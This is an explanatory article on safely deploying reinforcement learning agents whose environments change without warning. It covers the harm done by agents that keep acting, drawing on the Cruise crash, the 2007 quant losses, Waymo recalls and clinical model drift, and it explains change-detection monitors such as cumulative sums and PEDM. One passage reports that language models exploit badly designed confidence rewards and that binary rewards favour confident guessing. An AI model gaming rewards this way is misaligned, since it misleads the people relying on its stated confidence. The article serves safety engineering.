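# Deploying reinforcement learning agents safely when their environment can change without warning

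## What is an unannounced change, and why does a trained agent not notice it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. At each step the agent observes its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. Over thousands or millions of steps, a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. The method has produced strong players of Go and StarCraft. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (Balloch, 2024) also lists recommender systems, industrial heating and cooling, and plasma control in fusion research among its uses.

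Most of these methods assume that the environment stays the same between training and use. When a warehouse lays a new floor, an exchange rewrites its rules or a hospital adopts a new drug protocol, that assumption no longer holds, but the agent usually carries on as before.

### The model behind a trained agent

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a reward function $R(s,a)$ and a transition function $P(s' \mid s,a)$, which gives the probability that the environment moves to state $s'$ after the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. For a robot that carries boxes, the state might include its position, speed and load, and the actions are motor commands. The reward could be a point for each delivery, minus a penalty for each collision. The transition function depends on the physics of the wheels, floor and cargo,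 and on what nearby people do. The agent seldom has access to the full state and instead receives an observation, such as a camera image, that gives partial information about it.

Training searches for a policy, the learned rule that turns an observation into an action. The best policy is the one with the highest expected return, which is the sum of future rewards

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

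where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In most applications nobody writes $P$ down. The agent samples it by acting, often in a simulator, and the policy ends up fitted to it. Neither $P$ nor $R$ carries a time index, which is the assumption of stationarity. An unannounced change violates it: up to some step $\tau$ the environment follows $P$, from $\tau$ onwards it follows a different $P'$, and no signal marks the switch.

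A person would learn $P'$ from experience. Most deployed agents cannot, because developers freeze the policy at release. Balloch notes that deep-learning practice treats deployment as test time, when the model no longer learns. This is reasonable, because further training on new data can erase old skills, and the agent may lack what it needs to train. Hansen, Jangir and colleagues (2020) point out in *Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation during Deployment* that an agent cannot simply keep training in a new environment that offers no reward signal.

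Agents that learn in context are a partial exception. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys these agents, whose parameters stay fixed but whose behaviour adapts to a running record of recent observations, actions and rewards. Such an agent could in principle respond to a change, but its record would then mix valid evidence with stale evidence. Run and Ding object that the field's common tests (average improvement and success on held-out tasks) do not show whether an agent can separate the two.

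### What counts as a novelty

*Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2025) uses "novelty" to mean a sudden, permanent change in what the agent observes or how the environment responds that occurs after training and that training did not anticipate.

An unannounced change is permanent, so a one-off anomaly, such as a single corrupted camera frame, does not count. Neither does a temporary disturbance, such as a rain shower or an hour of market panic, after which the old policy works again. The change is also sudden, which rules out slow drift, such as a joint that stiffens over months. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) models drift as a hidden parameter that moves gradually, for instance along a noisy sine wave, so old conditions can come back.

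These distinctions are harder to draw once an agent is deployed. When a camera gives its first strange reading, nobody can tell whether glare has briefly struck the lens or a technician has fitted a different one; only time shows that a change is permanent. If a joint stiffens gradually while a robot is switched off for months, the change is sudden for the robot when it restarts. A rain shower that outlasts a delivery is effectively permanent for that delivery. A monitor built to detect novelties will therefore encounter all of these cases, and its designer has to decide how long to wait before treating a disturbance as lasting.

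Novelty is not necessarily dangerous, either. Balloch sorts novelties by their effect on the best solution, using a grid world in which the agent must reach a goal. A "barrier" novelty makes the best route longer, for example when a door that needed one key now needs two. A "shortcut" makes it shorter, because the door no longer needs a key. After a "delta", the agent needs a different key but no extra steps. Some changes do not affect the best behaviour at all. If lava in the grid world becomes harmless, an agent trained to avoid it only takes a longer route than necessary, but if harmless lava becomes deadly, an agent trained to cross it will still walk in.

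### What can change

Sometimes the environment works as before, but the agent's observations of it become wrong. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) call this a sensory anomaly in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*. Their example is dust or a smudge on a robot's camera lens, which produces the same systematic error in every frame, whereas ordinary sensor noise would average out.

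A change in the transition function, which Nasvytis and colleagues call a semantic anomaly, is a change in the world itself. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) imitates a shift in payload or friction in a lunar-lander game by multiplying each step's movement by a constant, which reaches 2.5 at full severity. If the box-carrying robot in a real warehouse starts to receive boxes twice as heavy, it will brake where it always has and stop too late.

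The effect of the agent's actions can change too. Formally, this is also a change in $P$, but it may stay invisible until the agent takes the affected action. Mittag and colleagues simulate a stuck actuator, where the engine repeats a single command regardless of what the policy issues.

People and other agents are also part of the environment, and they change for their own reasons. Balloch recalls that the professional player MaNa, after only a handful of games against the StarCraft agent AlphaStar, found a strategy it could not counter, and that researchers found one that beat the Go program KataGo in 14 games out of 15. Neither agent adapted. These cases stretch the definition of an unannounced change a little, because the opponents changed only how they played, using strategies the rules had always allowed.

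Suppose an execution agent, which splits a large order into many small trades, learned in a market where sellers were plentiful near the close, so waiting was profitable. If a large dealer withdraws, the agent will still wait, then have to buy the remainder in a hurry at poor prices. Similarly, suppose a dosing aid learned from patients who received no drug before their first blood test, and the hospital then starts treatment on arrival. The same readings now come from partly treated patients, but the aid still recommends doses for untreated ones.

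Run and Ding add two sources of change that matter for language-model agents. Users may start to want something different, which changes the reward function, and a software tool that the agent calls may change its format, so that a command that used to work fails.

### Why the policy gives no warning

A typical policy is a neural network that scores each available action and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The lunar lander, for example, can fire its left, main or right engine, or do nothing, and the network selects one of these four actions even when its input is pure static. The probabilities only compare the four actions with each other, so 99% on the main engine doesn't indicate whether anything like the current input occurred in training.

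Agents that estimate returns have the same gap. The Deep Q-Network, a widely used design, predicts the return of each action and chooses the action with the highest prediction. *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that it has no uncertainty estimate by default. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the environment, such as the roll of a die, while epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data and should rise in unfamiliar conditions. *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proposed estimating epistemic uncertainty to prevent silent failures, for example by handing control to a human supervisor. A designer has to add the extra machinery for this.

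Ordinary rewards give an agent no incentive to warn that a situation looks unfamiliar. Such a warning is normally not among its available actions, and where it is, it may earn nothing. The clearest evidence comes from language models, which can put the warning into words. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) examines the usual scheme of one point for a correct answer and zero otherwise. A model with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ on average by guessing and zero by abstaining, so guessing scores higher on average whenever $p$ is above zero.

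Their remedy has the model state a confidence $q$ along with its answer, and subtracts from the reward the squared gap between $q$ and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). The expected reward is highest when $q = p$, the true probability that the answer is right. That maximum is $p^2$, so the model still gains by being accurate. On the question set used for training, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 0.37 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.03 with the new reward. On six unfamiliar question sets, it was 0.46 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.21 with the new reward, compared with 0.40 for the model before any reinforcement learning.

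Ordinary training made matters worse on unfamiliar material, and the better reward helped considerably. But even the improved model's error was seven times larger on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones, and unfamiliar conditions are where a warning is needed. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that models exploit badly designed confidence rewards, which lowers accuracy, mostly on harder questions. These findings don't transfer directly to a robot's motor policy, though the incentive problem is the same.

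The agent's behaviour may still show signs of trouble. *ActProbe* (2026) finds that the actions of generative robot policies contain strong signs of coming failure, often before a person watching could see it. The policy has no component that detects these signs, so a second network had to be trained to detect them.

The agent's errors also compound. Mittag and colleagues stress that an agent's action helps determine its next observation, whereas an image classifier's output does not affect which picture it receives next. One misjudged action can therefore take the agent into conditions slightly further from its training, where its next action is likely to be worse.

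*Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) treats the opposite and harder case, in which a change leaves the deployed policy's behaviour statistically identical to normal. For example, if a vehicle's route contains only right turns, it will drive normally even after its steering can no longer turn left. No monitor can detect this fault by watching the vehicle drive that route, so it stays hidden until someone deliberately tests the steering or the route changes to include a left turn.

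### Why falling reward shows the change too late

Zollicoffer and colleagues argue against relying on a drop in reward as the signal to stop an agent in high-stakes settings, because by the time a bad reward arrives it may be too late to recover. The robot with the heavy boxes receives its normal reward until it collides. Many tasks also give rewards rarely, at the end of a long sequence of actions, and Run and Ding describe settings where evidence of a change arrives only after irreversible early choices. The dosing aid has this problem if its reward depends on how patients fare weeks later.

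Frequent rewards are of limited help because they are often noisy. Hudson River Trading's *Intern Spotlight* (2026) describes noisy rewards as the main challenge in training an agent to execute trades. In a student project, *Using AI to Develop Optimal Trade Execution Strategies*, Kitikov, Maxwell and Papka (2026) built an agent that traded once a day in simulation and beat a fixed schedule in roughly two-thirds of runs. Such an agent loses to the schedule about one day in three even when nothing has changed. If the days are independent, three losses in a row happen by chance about once in 27 tries, and five in a row about once in 243. An operator who wants to see five straight losses must wait at least a full trading week, and longer if the agent still wins on some days after the change.

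It is also hard to tell from a fall in reward what caused it. Many deployments have no reward to monitor, because the simulator computed it from information that the real machine does not have.

### Where these agents are in use in 2026

Language models are the most widespread case. Developers first train them on text. The reasoning models that Damani and colleagues describe then go through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Companies now use such models as agents that write software and operate other programs. Reinforcement learning is only part of their training, so it may not be the cause of their failures.

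Makers of legged robots commonly train walking controllers by reinforcement learning in simulation, then install them with no further learning. Humanoid robots are at an earlier stage. Verdict's *Siemens trials Nvidia-powered humanoid robot for factory logistics* describes a robot whose developers trained its actions with reinforcement learning in simulation. In a trial at a Siemens electronics factory in Erlangen, it moved 60 containers an hour for more than eight hours, with a success rate above 90%. At that rate, the robot could still fail as often as about once every ten minutes, so people might not distinguish the effects of a real change from ordinary failures for a while.

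The logistics company GXO plans to bring in up to 1,000 humanoid robots over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). This is evidence about humanoids in general, not specifically those trained with reinforcement learning. Agia (2026) observes in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* that the most compelling results in robot manipulation so far have come from imitating human demonstrations. Policies trained this way also map observations to actions, and a shift in conditions can undermine them too.

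It is harder to tell how widely trading firms use these agents. Most public examples are research. Hudson River Trading's agent was an internship project that learned in a simulator built from historical data, and Kitikov and colleagues warn that live markets would differ substantially from their training data. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a November 2025 CFA Institute brief for investment professionals, covers execution, hedging and market making. It advises running a new policy in "shadow mode" beside the existing process before it trades. It also describes the methods as "poised to become" indispensable, which suggests that wide adoption is still to come. But trading firms have good reason to keep working strategies secret, so the lack of published live systems is weak evidence that none exist.

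Zollicoffer and colleagues write that for robots, agents that interact with people, and financial systems, continuing to run the policy after the environment changes unexpectedly may be dangerous enough to justify halting the agent. An operator would then work out how best to retrain it. The detector they propose compares the predictions of a learned world model with what the agent observes. They treat how to respond to an alarm as "out of scope".

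## What harm follows when an agent keeps acting after a change?

When an agent misses a change, the damage depends on how long it keeps acting and how harmful its actions are. Five events mark the course of such an incident. The first is the change itself, when the environment stops behaving as it did in training. The alarm comes when a monitor detects the change. The fallback, such as braking to a halt, then replaces the learned policy. At the takeover, a person starts making the decisions or controlling the system directly, and at the return to service, the agent regains control.

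Real incidents often skip some of these events or reorder them. If the monitor raises no alarm, a bystander may still trigger a takeover by pressing the emergency stop. Some changes stay hidden at first, such as a steering fault that affects only left turns on a route that has none. The detection delay starts only when the monitor could first observe the fault.

### Rate and time

Let $\tau$ be the moment of the change and $t_{\text{safe}}$ the moment when the system reaches a safe state, a condition it can hold without causing further harm while it waits for help. If $h(t)$ is the extra harm per second compared with normal operation, the total is

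$$H = \int_{\tau}^{t_{\text{safe}}} h(t)\,dt$$

When harm accrues steadily, the total is the rate of harm multiplied by its duration. A designer can lower the rate, for instance with a speed limit or a cap on order size, or shorten the duration. The duration includes any period when the change is hidden, the detection delay, the switch to the fallback, and the time the fallback takes to reach a safe state.

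Suppose a warehouse robot moves at $v$ = 1.5 metres per second and its monitor takes half a second to raise the alarm. The robot travels 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 metres before it starts to brake. If it slows by $a$ = 1.5 metres per second every second, braking takes another $v^2/2a$ = 0.75 metres. The robot therefore stops 1.5 metres beyond the point where the monitor could first observe the change, and does not reach a person standing two metres away.

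Now suppose the change is a heavier load, which halves the deceleration. The braking distance doubles to 1.5 metres, the total rises to 2.25 metres, and the robot hits the person. To prevent this, the monitor would have to raise the alarm within a third of a second. At half the speed, the robot would need only 0.75 metres in total, because braking distance falls with the square of speed. The heavier load makes the fallback worse as well as the policy, so engineers can no longer rely on a stopping distance they measured before the change.

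Software agents can do damage much faster than people can respond. If a trading agent sends 100 orders a second and a change takes half a second to detect, it sends 50 orders before anyone is alerted. If it has no automatic fallback, and a person needs a minute to read the alert and find the right switch, it sends another 6,000. The broker Knight Capital had this kind of problem in 2012, when its trading software kept sending unintended orders while staff looked for the fault.

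Multiplying a rate by a time works reasonably well when each second does about the same damage. Often the later seconds do more.

### Errors that lead to less familiar situations

A simple worst case gives an idea of how quickly an agent's errors can compound. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on one step in 1,000 while conditions are familiar. If it recovers each time, it makes 0.1 mistakes on average over 100 steps. If instead the first mistake puts it somewhere so strange that every later action is wrong too, the expected number of wrong steps is

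$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\right) \approx \frac{\varepsilon T^2}{2}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the chance of a mistake per step and $T$ the number of steps. (The approximation holds when $\varepsilon T$ is small.) With the numbers above this comes to about 5, or fifty times as many. Most agents probably fall somewhere in between, but in the worst case, doubling the time before the system stops roughly quadruples the number of wrong actions.

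A robotaxi collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows how one wrong inference can make a situation worse. The car belonged to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, which released an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent (Cruise, 2024). The car used a deep-learning model to predict how other road users would move, and separate collision software to decide how to stop after an impact. Cruise has not disclosed whether reinforcement learning played any part, and the errors that matter most here were in the collision software and the map.

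A woman crossing against the signal had paused in the lane next to the Cruise car's when a human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the Cruise car's path. Times in the table start from the moment the Cruise car touched her.

| Seconds | What happened |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at 21.7 mph (35 km/h) |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 6.5 metres ahead of the point of contact |
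| −0.25 | The car sends its first braking and steering commands |
| 0 | Its front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a brief stop |
| 1.83 | It starts to move again, dragging her |
| 5.8 | A fault check detects a mismatch in wheel rotation and triggers a stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

The collision software detected the impact and used the woman's tracked position just before contact to work out which side of the car had been hit. But at that moment the car's lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detected only one of her legs, raised and bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and classed a frontal collision as a side impact.

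The car would have made an emergency stop and stayed put after a frontal collision of this kind, but it was programmed to respond to a side impact by pulling over in the outermost lane, away from traffic. It was already in that lane, but its stored map mislabeled the lane's edge, so the software did not accept the spot as a place to stop. The car started moving again a twentieth of a second after it had stopped.

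The car dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but never identified or tracked them. A check for mechanical faults ended the manoeuvre. Her body was resisting the car's motion, so one rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, and the car treated this as a malfunction. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet (30 metres).

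The car came to rest with a tyre on at least one of her legs. She survived, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The injuries caused by the dragging are hard to separate from those caused by the two impacts, but California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that the manoeuvre increased the risk of further injury and may have caused further injury.

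The first impact is more open to argument. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided the pedestrian entirely by braking 0.78 seconds before contact. It braked about half a second later than that, after travelling more than four metres further. Exponent also concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman puts more weight on the preceding seconds, when the car kept accelerating while tracking her as she was stuck in the next lane with the Nissan heading for her. They largely agree about the second movement. Exponent thinks an alert driver would have known they had hit something and would have investigated before driving on.

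A collision is a one-off event, so it doesn't meet the definition of a novelty, but this one left the car in a new condition that lasted for the rest of the drive. There was a person underneath the car, and its software planned as if there weren't. In the terms of the timeline, the alarm came promptly, but the fallback of pulling over caused the harm. The industry calls the state that the car was trying to reach a "minimal risk condition", which Koopman notes means only a stable stop and does not guarantee that the risk is minimal. Koopman argues that the car should have needed permission from remote staff before it moved. They connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over by then.

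### Actions that cannot be undone

Stopping the car limited the woman's injuries but could not reverse them. When an action is irreversible, an alarm is useful only if it comes before the action, and the average rate of harm is a poor guide to how much time there is to raise one. Suppose that after a change an agent has a 1% chance of doing something irreversible at each step. The chance that it has not yet done so after $n$ steps is $0.99^n$, which falls to about one half after 69 steps, or about seven seconds at ten steps a second.

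Giving a drug is irreversible in this sense, and so is deleting the only copy of a file. Selling shares may not be fully reversible either, since the price may have moved by the time the seller buys them back, and the seller's own trades may have helped to move it.

### Many copies failing together

Agents are also easy to copy, so a single change can make many of them fail at once. If ten robots each have a 1% chance of failing on any given day and fail independently, two or more will fail on the same day only about once in 230 days, and all ten will almost never fail together. If they share a policy and the same change defeats all of them, all ten will fail together on one day in a hundred. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but with a shared policy the operators need enough people to handle ten failures at once.

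Separately built systems can behave like copies too, if they have learned from the same data. In August 2007 this happened to a group of hedge funds that traded shares using statistical models. The funds bought shares that their models favoured and sold short those they disfavoured, which involves borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back more cheaply. Because the funds held equal amounts on both sides, a general rise or fall in the market should have had little effect on them. Nothing suggests that they used reinforcement learning, but an agent trained on the same price history could hold much the same positions.

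During the week of 6 August, several of these funds suffered losses far outside their experience. Press reports put the damage for the month so far at between 5% and 30%. Other markets had moved little on 7 and 8 August, when the heavy losses began. Since the funds keep their positions secret, Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy of the same general type. Each day it buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short the ones that did better. The weight of share $i$ on day $t$ is

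$$\omega_{i,t} = -\frac{1}{N}\left(R_{i,t-1} - R_{m,t-1}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of shares, $R_i$ the share's return and $R_m$ the average return. The strategy makes money when yesterday's price movements partly reverse and loses money when they continue.

Khandani and Lo's explanation is that at least one large fund sold off a portfolio of this kind in a hurry, perhaps to raise cash after losses on credit investments. Its sales lowered the prices of shares that similar funds owned, and its purchases to close short positions raised the prices of shares they had bet against, so they all lost money at once. Many of them then reduced their positions by making the same trades, some by choice and others because they had reached their lenders' limits. Cutting risk is a sensible fallback for one fund, but it prolonged the losses when many funds did it together.

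The funds were also heavily leveraged. The simulated strategy's average daily return fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007 (before trading costs) as more money went into such strategies, and funds typically borrowed more to keep their profits up. Khandani and Lo therefore assumed positions worth eight times the fund's capital, for example $100 million of shares bought and $100 million sold short on $25 million of capital. With that leverage, the strategy lost 4.64% on Tuesday, 11.33% on Wednesday and 11.43% on Thursday, a little over a quarter of its capital in three days. At the more ordinary two-to-one ratio, it lost 6.85% over the same three days.

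On Friday the leveraged strategy gained 23.67%. A fund that had kept its positions the same size all week would have lost 1.72%. A fund that had adjusted them every day to keep its leverage at eight to one would have lost about 5.5%, because it would have been smaller when prices recovered. A fund that had sold everything on Thursday evening would have made most of its loss permanent.

Khandani and Lo call these conclusions tentative because they rest on a simulation and other indirect evidence. Using records of individual transactions, Khandani and Lo (2011) later dated a brief sell-off to the morning of 1 August and a longer one to 6 August, from the opening of the market until 1 pm. They also found that traders who normally stand ready to buy and sell began withdrawing money on 8 August. On this account, the trouble began at least a day before the simulated strategy's worst losses.

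Prices recovered much of their losses within the week, so the disturbance was temporary, and an agent that kept trading would have done better than one that stopped. Nobody could be sure of that on Thursday, and lenders might not have let a heavily indebted fund wait. The episode shows that selling as a fallback and reacting to false alarms can both do harm.

A more direct case is Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, whose fleet runs the same software. In June 2026 it recalled all 3,871 of its cars that could drive on freeways without a person at the wheel. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), its filing with the US road-safety regulator, states that the cars might enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. The software sometimes did not recognise the zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo does not explain in the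 filing how it trained the software. The filing reports an increased risk of collisions and mentions no injuries.

On 11 April, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into a construction zone, and five more such events followed on 19 April. These closures were planned in advance, but the cars behaved as if they were unannounced. The company's safety committee began reviewing the events on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars recognised and responded to closures. But on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into lanes where construction was under way.

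The committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again. Waymo decided on a recall on 8 June, started installing new software on 16 June and began returning the cars to freeways on 25 June. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more priority and slows the car when it may be inside one. Waymo also gave its remote staff more scope to help a car that has entered a zone.

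Because the cars share software, a road layout that one car mishandles is likely to cause the same problem for the next, so a single event is evidence about the whole fleet. The review began nine days after the first event in Phoenix, and five of the six events there happened on the last day before it. Keeping Waymo's cars off the affected freeways after the first event would probably have prevented the other five. Shared software also allows one correction to fix every car, and by 29 June all of Waymo's driverless cars had the update.

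The recall over construction zones was Waymo's second in just over a month, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026). In May, Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) described cars that might detect a flooded lane on a faster road and slow down without stopping, which was too weak a response. Stopping can also cause harm, particularly when many cars do it at once, as Waymo's did during a San Francisco blackout.

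### Harm that builds up slowly

In a hospital, a decision system can go wrong for weeks without any obvious sign. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to study a model that predicts whether a patient will die in hospital within two weeks. The model isn't a reinforcement learning agent, because it learned from past outcomes and doesn't choose treatments. But a reinforcement learning agent that helped choose doses would depend on similar records.

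One of the hospitals changed how often it ordered BNP, a blood test that helps to diagnose heart failure, and D-dimer, a blood test that helps to rule out blood clots. The researchers measured the model's performance by AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who dies than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUROC of 1. After the change in BNP testing, AUROC fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system. After the change in D-dimer testing, it fell by 0.16 for digestive diseases and 0.11 for cancers and other tumours.

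These losses are large because the model had scored between 0.75 and 0.87 on the main diagnostic groups the researchers singled out, and a fall of 0.26 leaves it close to guessing. But the researchers detected no shift in the data after one change in practice, when two of the hospitals switched to a more sensitive test for troponin, a marker of heart damage. They ran all of this on past records, so no doctor acted on the bad predictions.

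The Epic Sepsis Model, by contrast, was already warning hospital staff of possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when COVID-19 arrived. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao et al., 2021) compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. Daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363 even though the number of patients fell by about a third. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many. The study did not measure the model's accuracy. The hospitals had cancelled routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker on average, so many of the extra alerts may have been correct, but they still took up time when staff had little to spare.

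*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested an intensive care sepsis model, trained on patients from 2008 to 2010, on patients from 2017 to 2019. For every 100 patients, the model missed one more case of sepsis and raised seven more false alarms than it had in the earlier period. This drift happened gradually over years, but if a sudden change had the same effect, a unit that admits 100 patients a month would miss about one extra case every month until somebody noticed.

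A decline in performance can take a long time to notice. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in routine use at a large healthcare organisation, which did not retrain or adjust them during the study. All four drifted from the performance they had shown in validation. The decline was more strongly associated with changes in how staff worked, which made data arrive late or not at all, than with changes in the patients. Checks against actual outcomes came late because the outcomes took time to occur and to reach the records. With a model like the one in Toronto, a doctor whose patient is surviving against expectations has to wait the full two weeks to know that the prediction was wrong.

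## How can a monitor tell that the environment has changed?

Most monitors rely on the agent's observations, because a new one arrives at every step, whereas outcomes and rewards often reveal a change too late. In these monitors, a model fitted to normal operation predicts the next observation. The monitor then measures how far the actual observation is from the prediction, and a decision rule triggers an alarm if the gap is large enough.

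Suppose a warehouse robot brakes from 1.5 metres per second, and the model predicts that it will slow to 1.35 in a tenth of a second. If the robot is carrying a box twice as heavy, it only slows to about 1.425. The difference between the actual and predicted speeds, here 0.075, is called the residual. It appears on the first braking step, before any collision. Residuals also vary when nothing has changed, so monitors usually divide them by their normal standard deviation. If that is 0.05 metres per second, the heavy box produces a residual of 1.5 standard deviations. About one normal step in 15 produces a residual at least this large in the same direction, so a single one is weak evidence that the environment has changed.

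### Adding up small surprises

The simplest decision rule raises an alarm whenever one residual exceeds a fixed limit, often three standard deviations. It works well for large, abrupt changes, but it ignores everything that happened before the current step. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page published a rule that accumulates evidence instead. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university lecture slides, gives this cumulative-sum rule as

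$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + z_t - k), \qquad C_0 = 0$$

where $z_t$ is the residual in standard deviations and $k$ is a small slack. The monitor raises an alarm when $C_t$ exceeds a threshold $h$. Without the slack, the sum would wander further and further from zero even when nothing had changed. The reset at zero prevents a long quiet period from building up a negative total that a real change would first have to cancel.

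This example applies the rule to ten invented residuals, with $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$. The environment changes just before step 4.

| Step | Residual $z_t$ | $z_t - 0.5$ | Sum $C_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| 7 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 4.0 |
| 8 | −0.1 | −0.6 | 3.4 |
| 9 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
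| 10 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 6.1 |

The alarm comes at step 10, on the seventh residual after the change. No residual reached three standard deviations, so the simple rule would never have raised an alarm. We can also use the sum to estimate when the change happened, by taking the step after the sum was last zero. Here that gives step 3, one step before the actual change.

An approximation by the statistician David Siegmund gives the average number of steps before a false alarm:

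$$L \approx \frac{e^{2kb} - 2kb - 1}{2k^2}, \qquad b = h + 1.166$$

With the settings above, this comes to about 938 steps. Replacing $k$ with $k - \delta$ gives the average time to detect a shift of $\delta$ standard deviations, which is 10.3 steps for a shift of one standard deviation. The simple three-standard-deviation rule gives false alarms more often, about every 741 steps, and takes longer to detect the same shift, about 44 steps. It does better on very large shifts, which it usually detects at the first step. Bourazas notes that practitioners often run both rules together.

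A robot that takes ten steps a second would have a false alarm about every minute and a half (938 steps), which is far too often. The interval between false alarms grows exponentially with the threshold $h$, while the detection delay grows only linearly. Raising $h$ from 5 to about 8.6 increases the interval to roughly an hour and the delay from 10 steps to about 18.

These figures depend on conditions that a deployed agent may not meet. The rule works best for a shift of $2k$, which no other rule with the same false alarm interval detects faster on average, so someone has to decide in advance what size of shift matters. The rule also suits sustained changes better than isolated ones, as Mittag and colleagues note in their benchmark.

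A sum that tracks upward shifts can also miss downward ones. With $k = 0.5$ and a threshold that gives a false alarm every 200 steps, Bourazas calculates that a downward shift of a quarter of a standard deviation would go about 970 steps without an alarm, so the change makes alarms less frequent. This could happen if a camera freezes on one frame, since a frozen picture is easy to predict. Adding a second sum for downward shifts solves the problem, but it roughly halves the interval between false alarms, from 938 steps to 469 with the original settings.

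The most serious condition for a robot is that the residuals must be independent. Bourazas gives an example in which a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring values cuts the interval between false alarms from 200 steps to 38. A robot's residuals are often correlated, because a rough patch of floor affects many steps in a row. The standard remedy is to model the correlation as well and apply the sum to what remains unexplained.

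### Predicting the effect of each action

The cumulative sum needs a good score to add up. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2023) gets its score from transition models, which predict the next state from the current state and the agent's action. Its monitor, PEDM, has five neural networks, each trained on a different random resample of the same normal runs. Each network outputs a mean and a variance for every feature of the next state. The variance represents randomness in the environment, while differences between the networks reflect gaps in the training data.

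At each step, PEDM draws 200 predictions from each network, 1,000 in all, and measures the squared error of each against what actually happened. The score is the smallest of these errors:

$$s_t = \min_{i} \frac{1}{d}\left\lVert \hat{s}^{(i)}_{t+1} - s_{t+1} \right\rVert^2$$

where $d$ is the number of features. Taking the smallest may seem too lenient, but consider a robot that pushes a box which may tip left or right. Both outcomes are normal, yet an average prediction would put the box somewhere in between and be wrong every time. With the smallest error, one correct prediction is enough to count a step as normal. The number of draws matters, because with enough of them one would land close to almost any outcome. Haider and colleagues did not run into this with 200 per network.

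They also tried using the spread of the predictions as the score, which did much worse. On a simulated arm that reaches for a target, its AUROC was 0.48, against 0.89 for the smallest error. AUROC here compares random steps after the change with random steps before it. They attribute the poor result to the networks often making similar, confident and wrong predictions in changed conditions. Agreement between models trained on the same data is therefore weak evidence that the environment has not changed.

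Haider and colleagues altered masses, forces or the agent's actions partway through runs of four simulated tasks. PEDM's average AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.96 for severe changes, and between 0.47 and 0.58 for changes of around 1%. Missing these small changes did little harm, because they reduced the policy's reward by at most 1%.

Including the action particularly helps when the policy can still correct for the change. In the task of balancing a pole on a cart, severe changes reduced the reward by only 2% because the policy corrected for them. A monitor that only checked whether each state resembled the training states had an AUROC of 0.49, since the pole stayed where it normally would. PEDM scored 0.96 because it compared each push with its immediate effect. It can therefore give a warning while the policy is still able to compensate.

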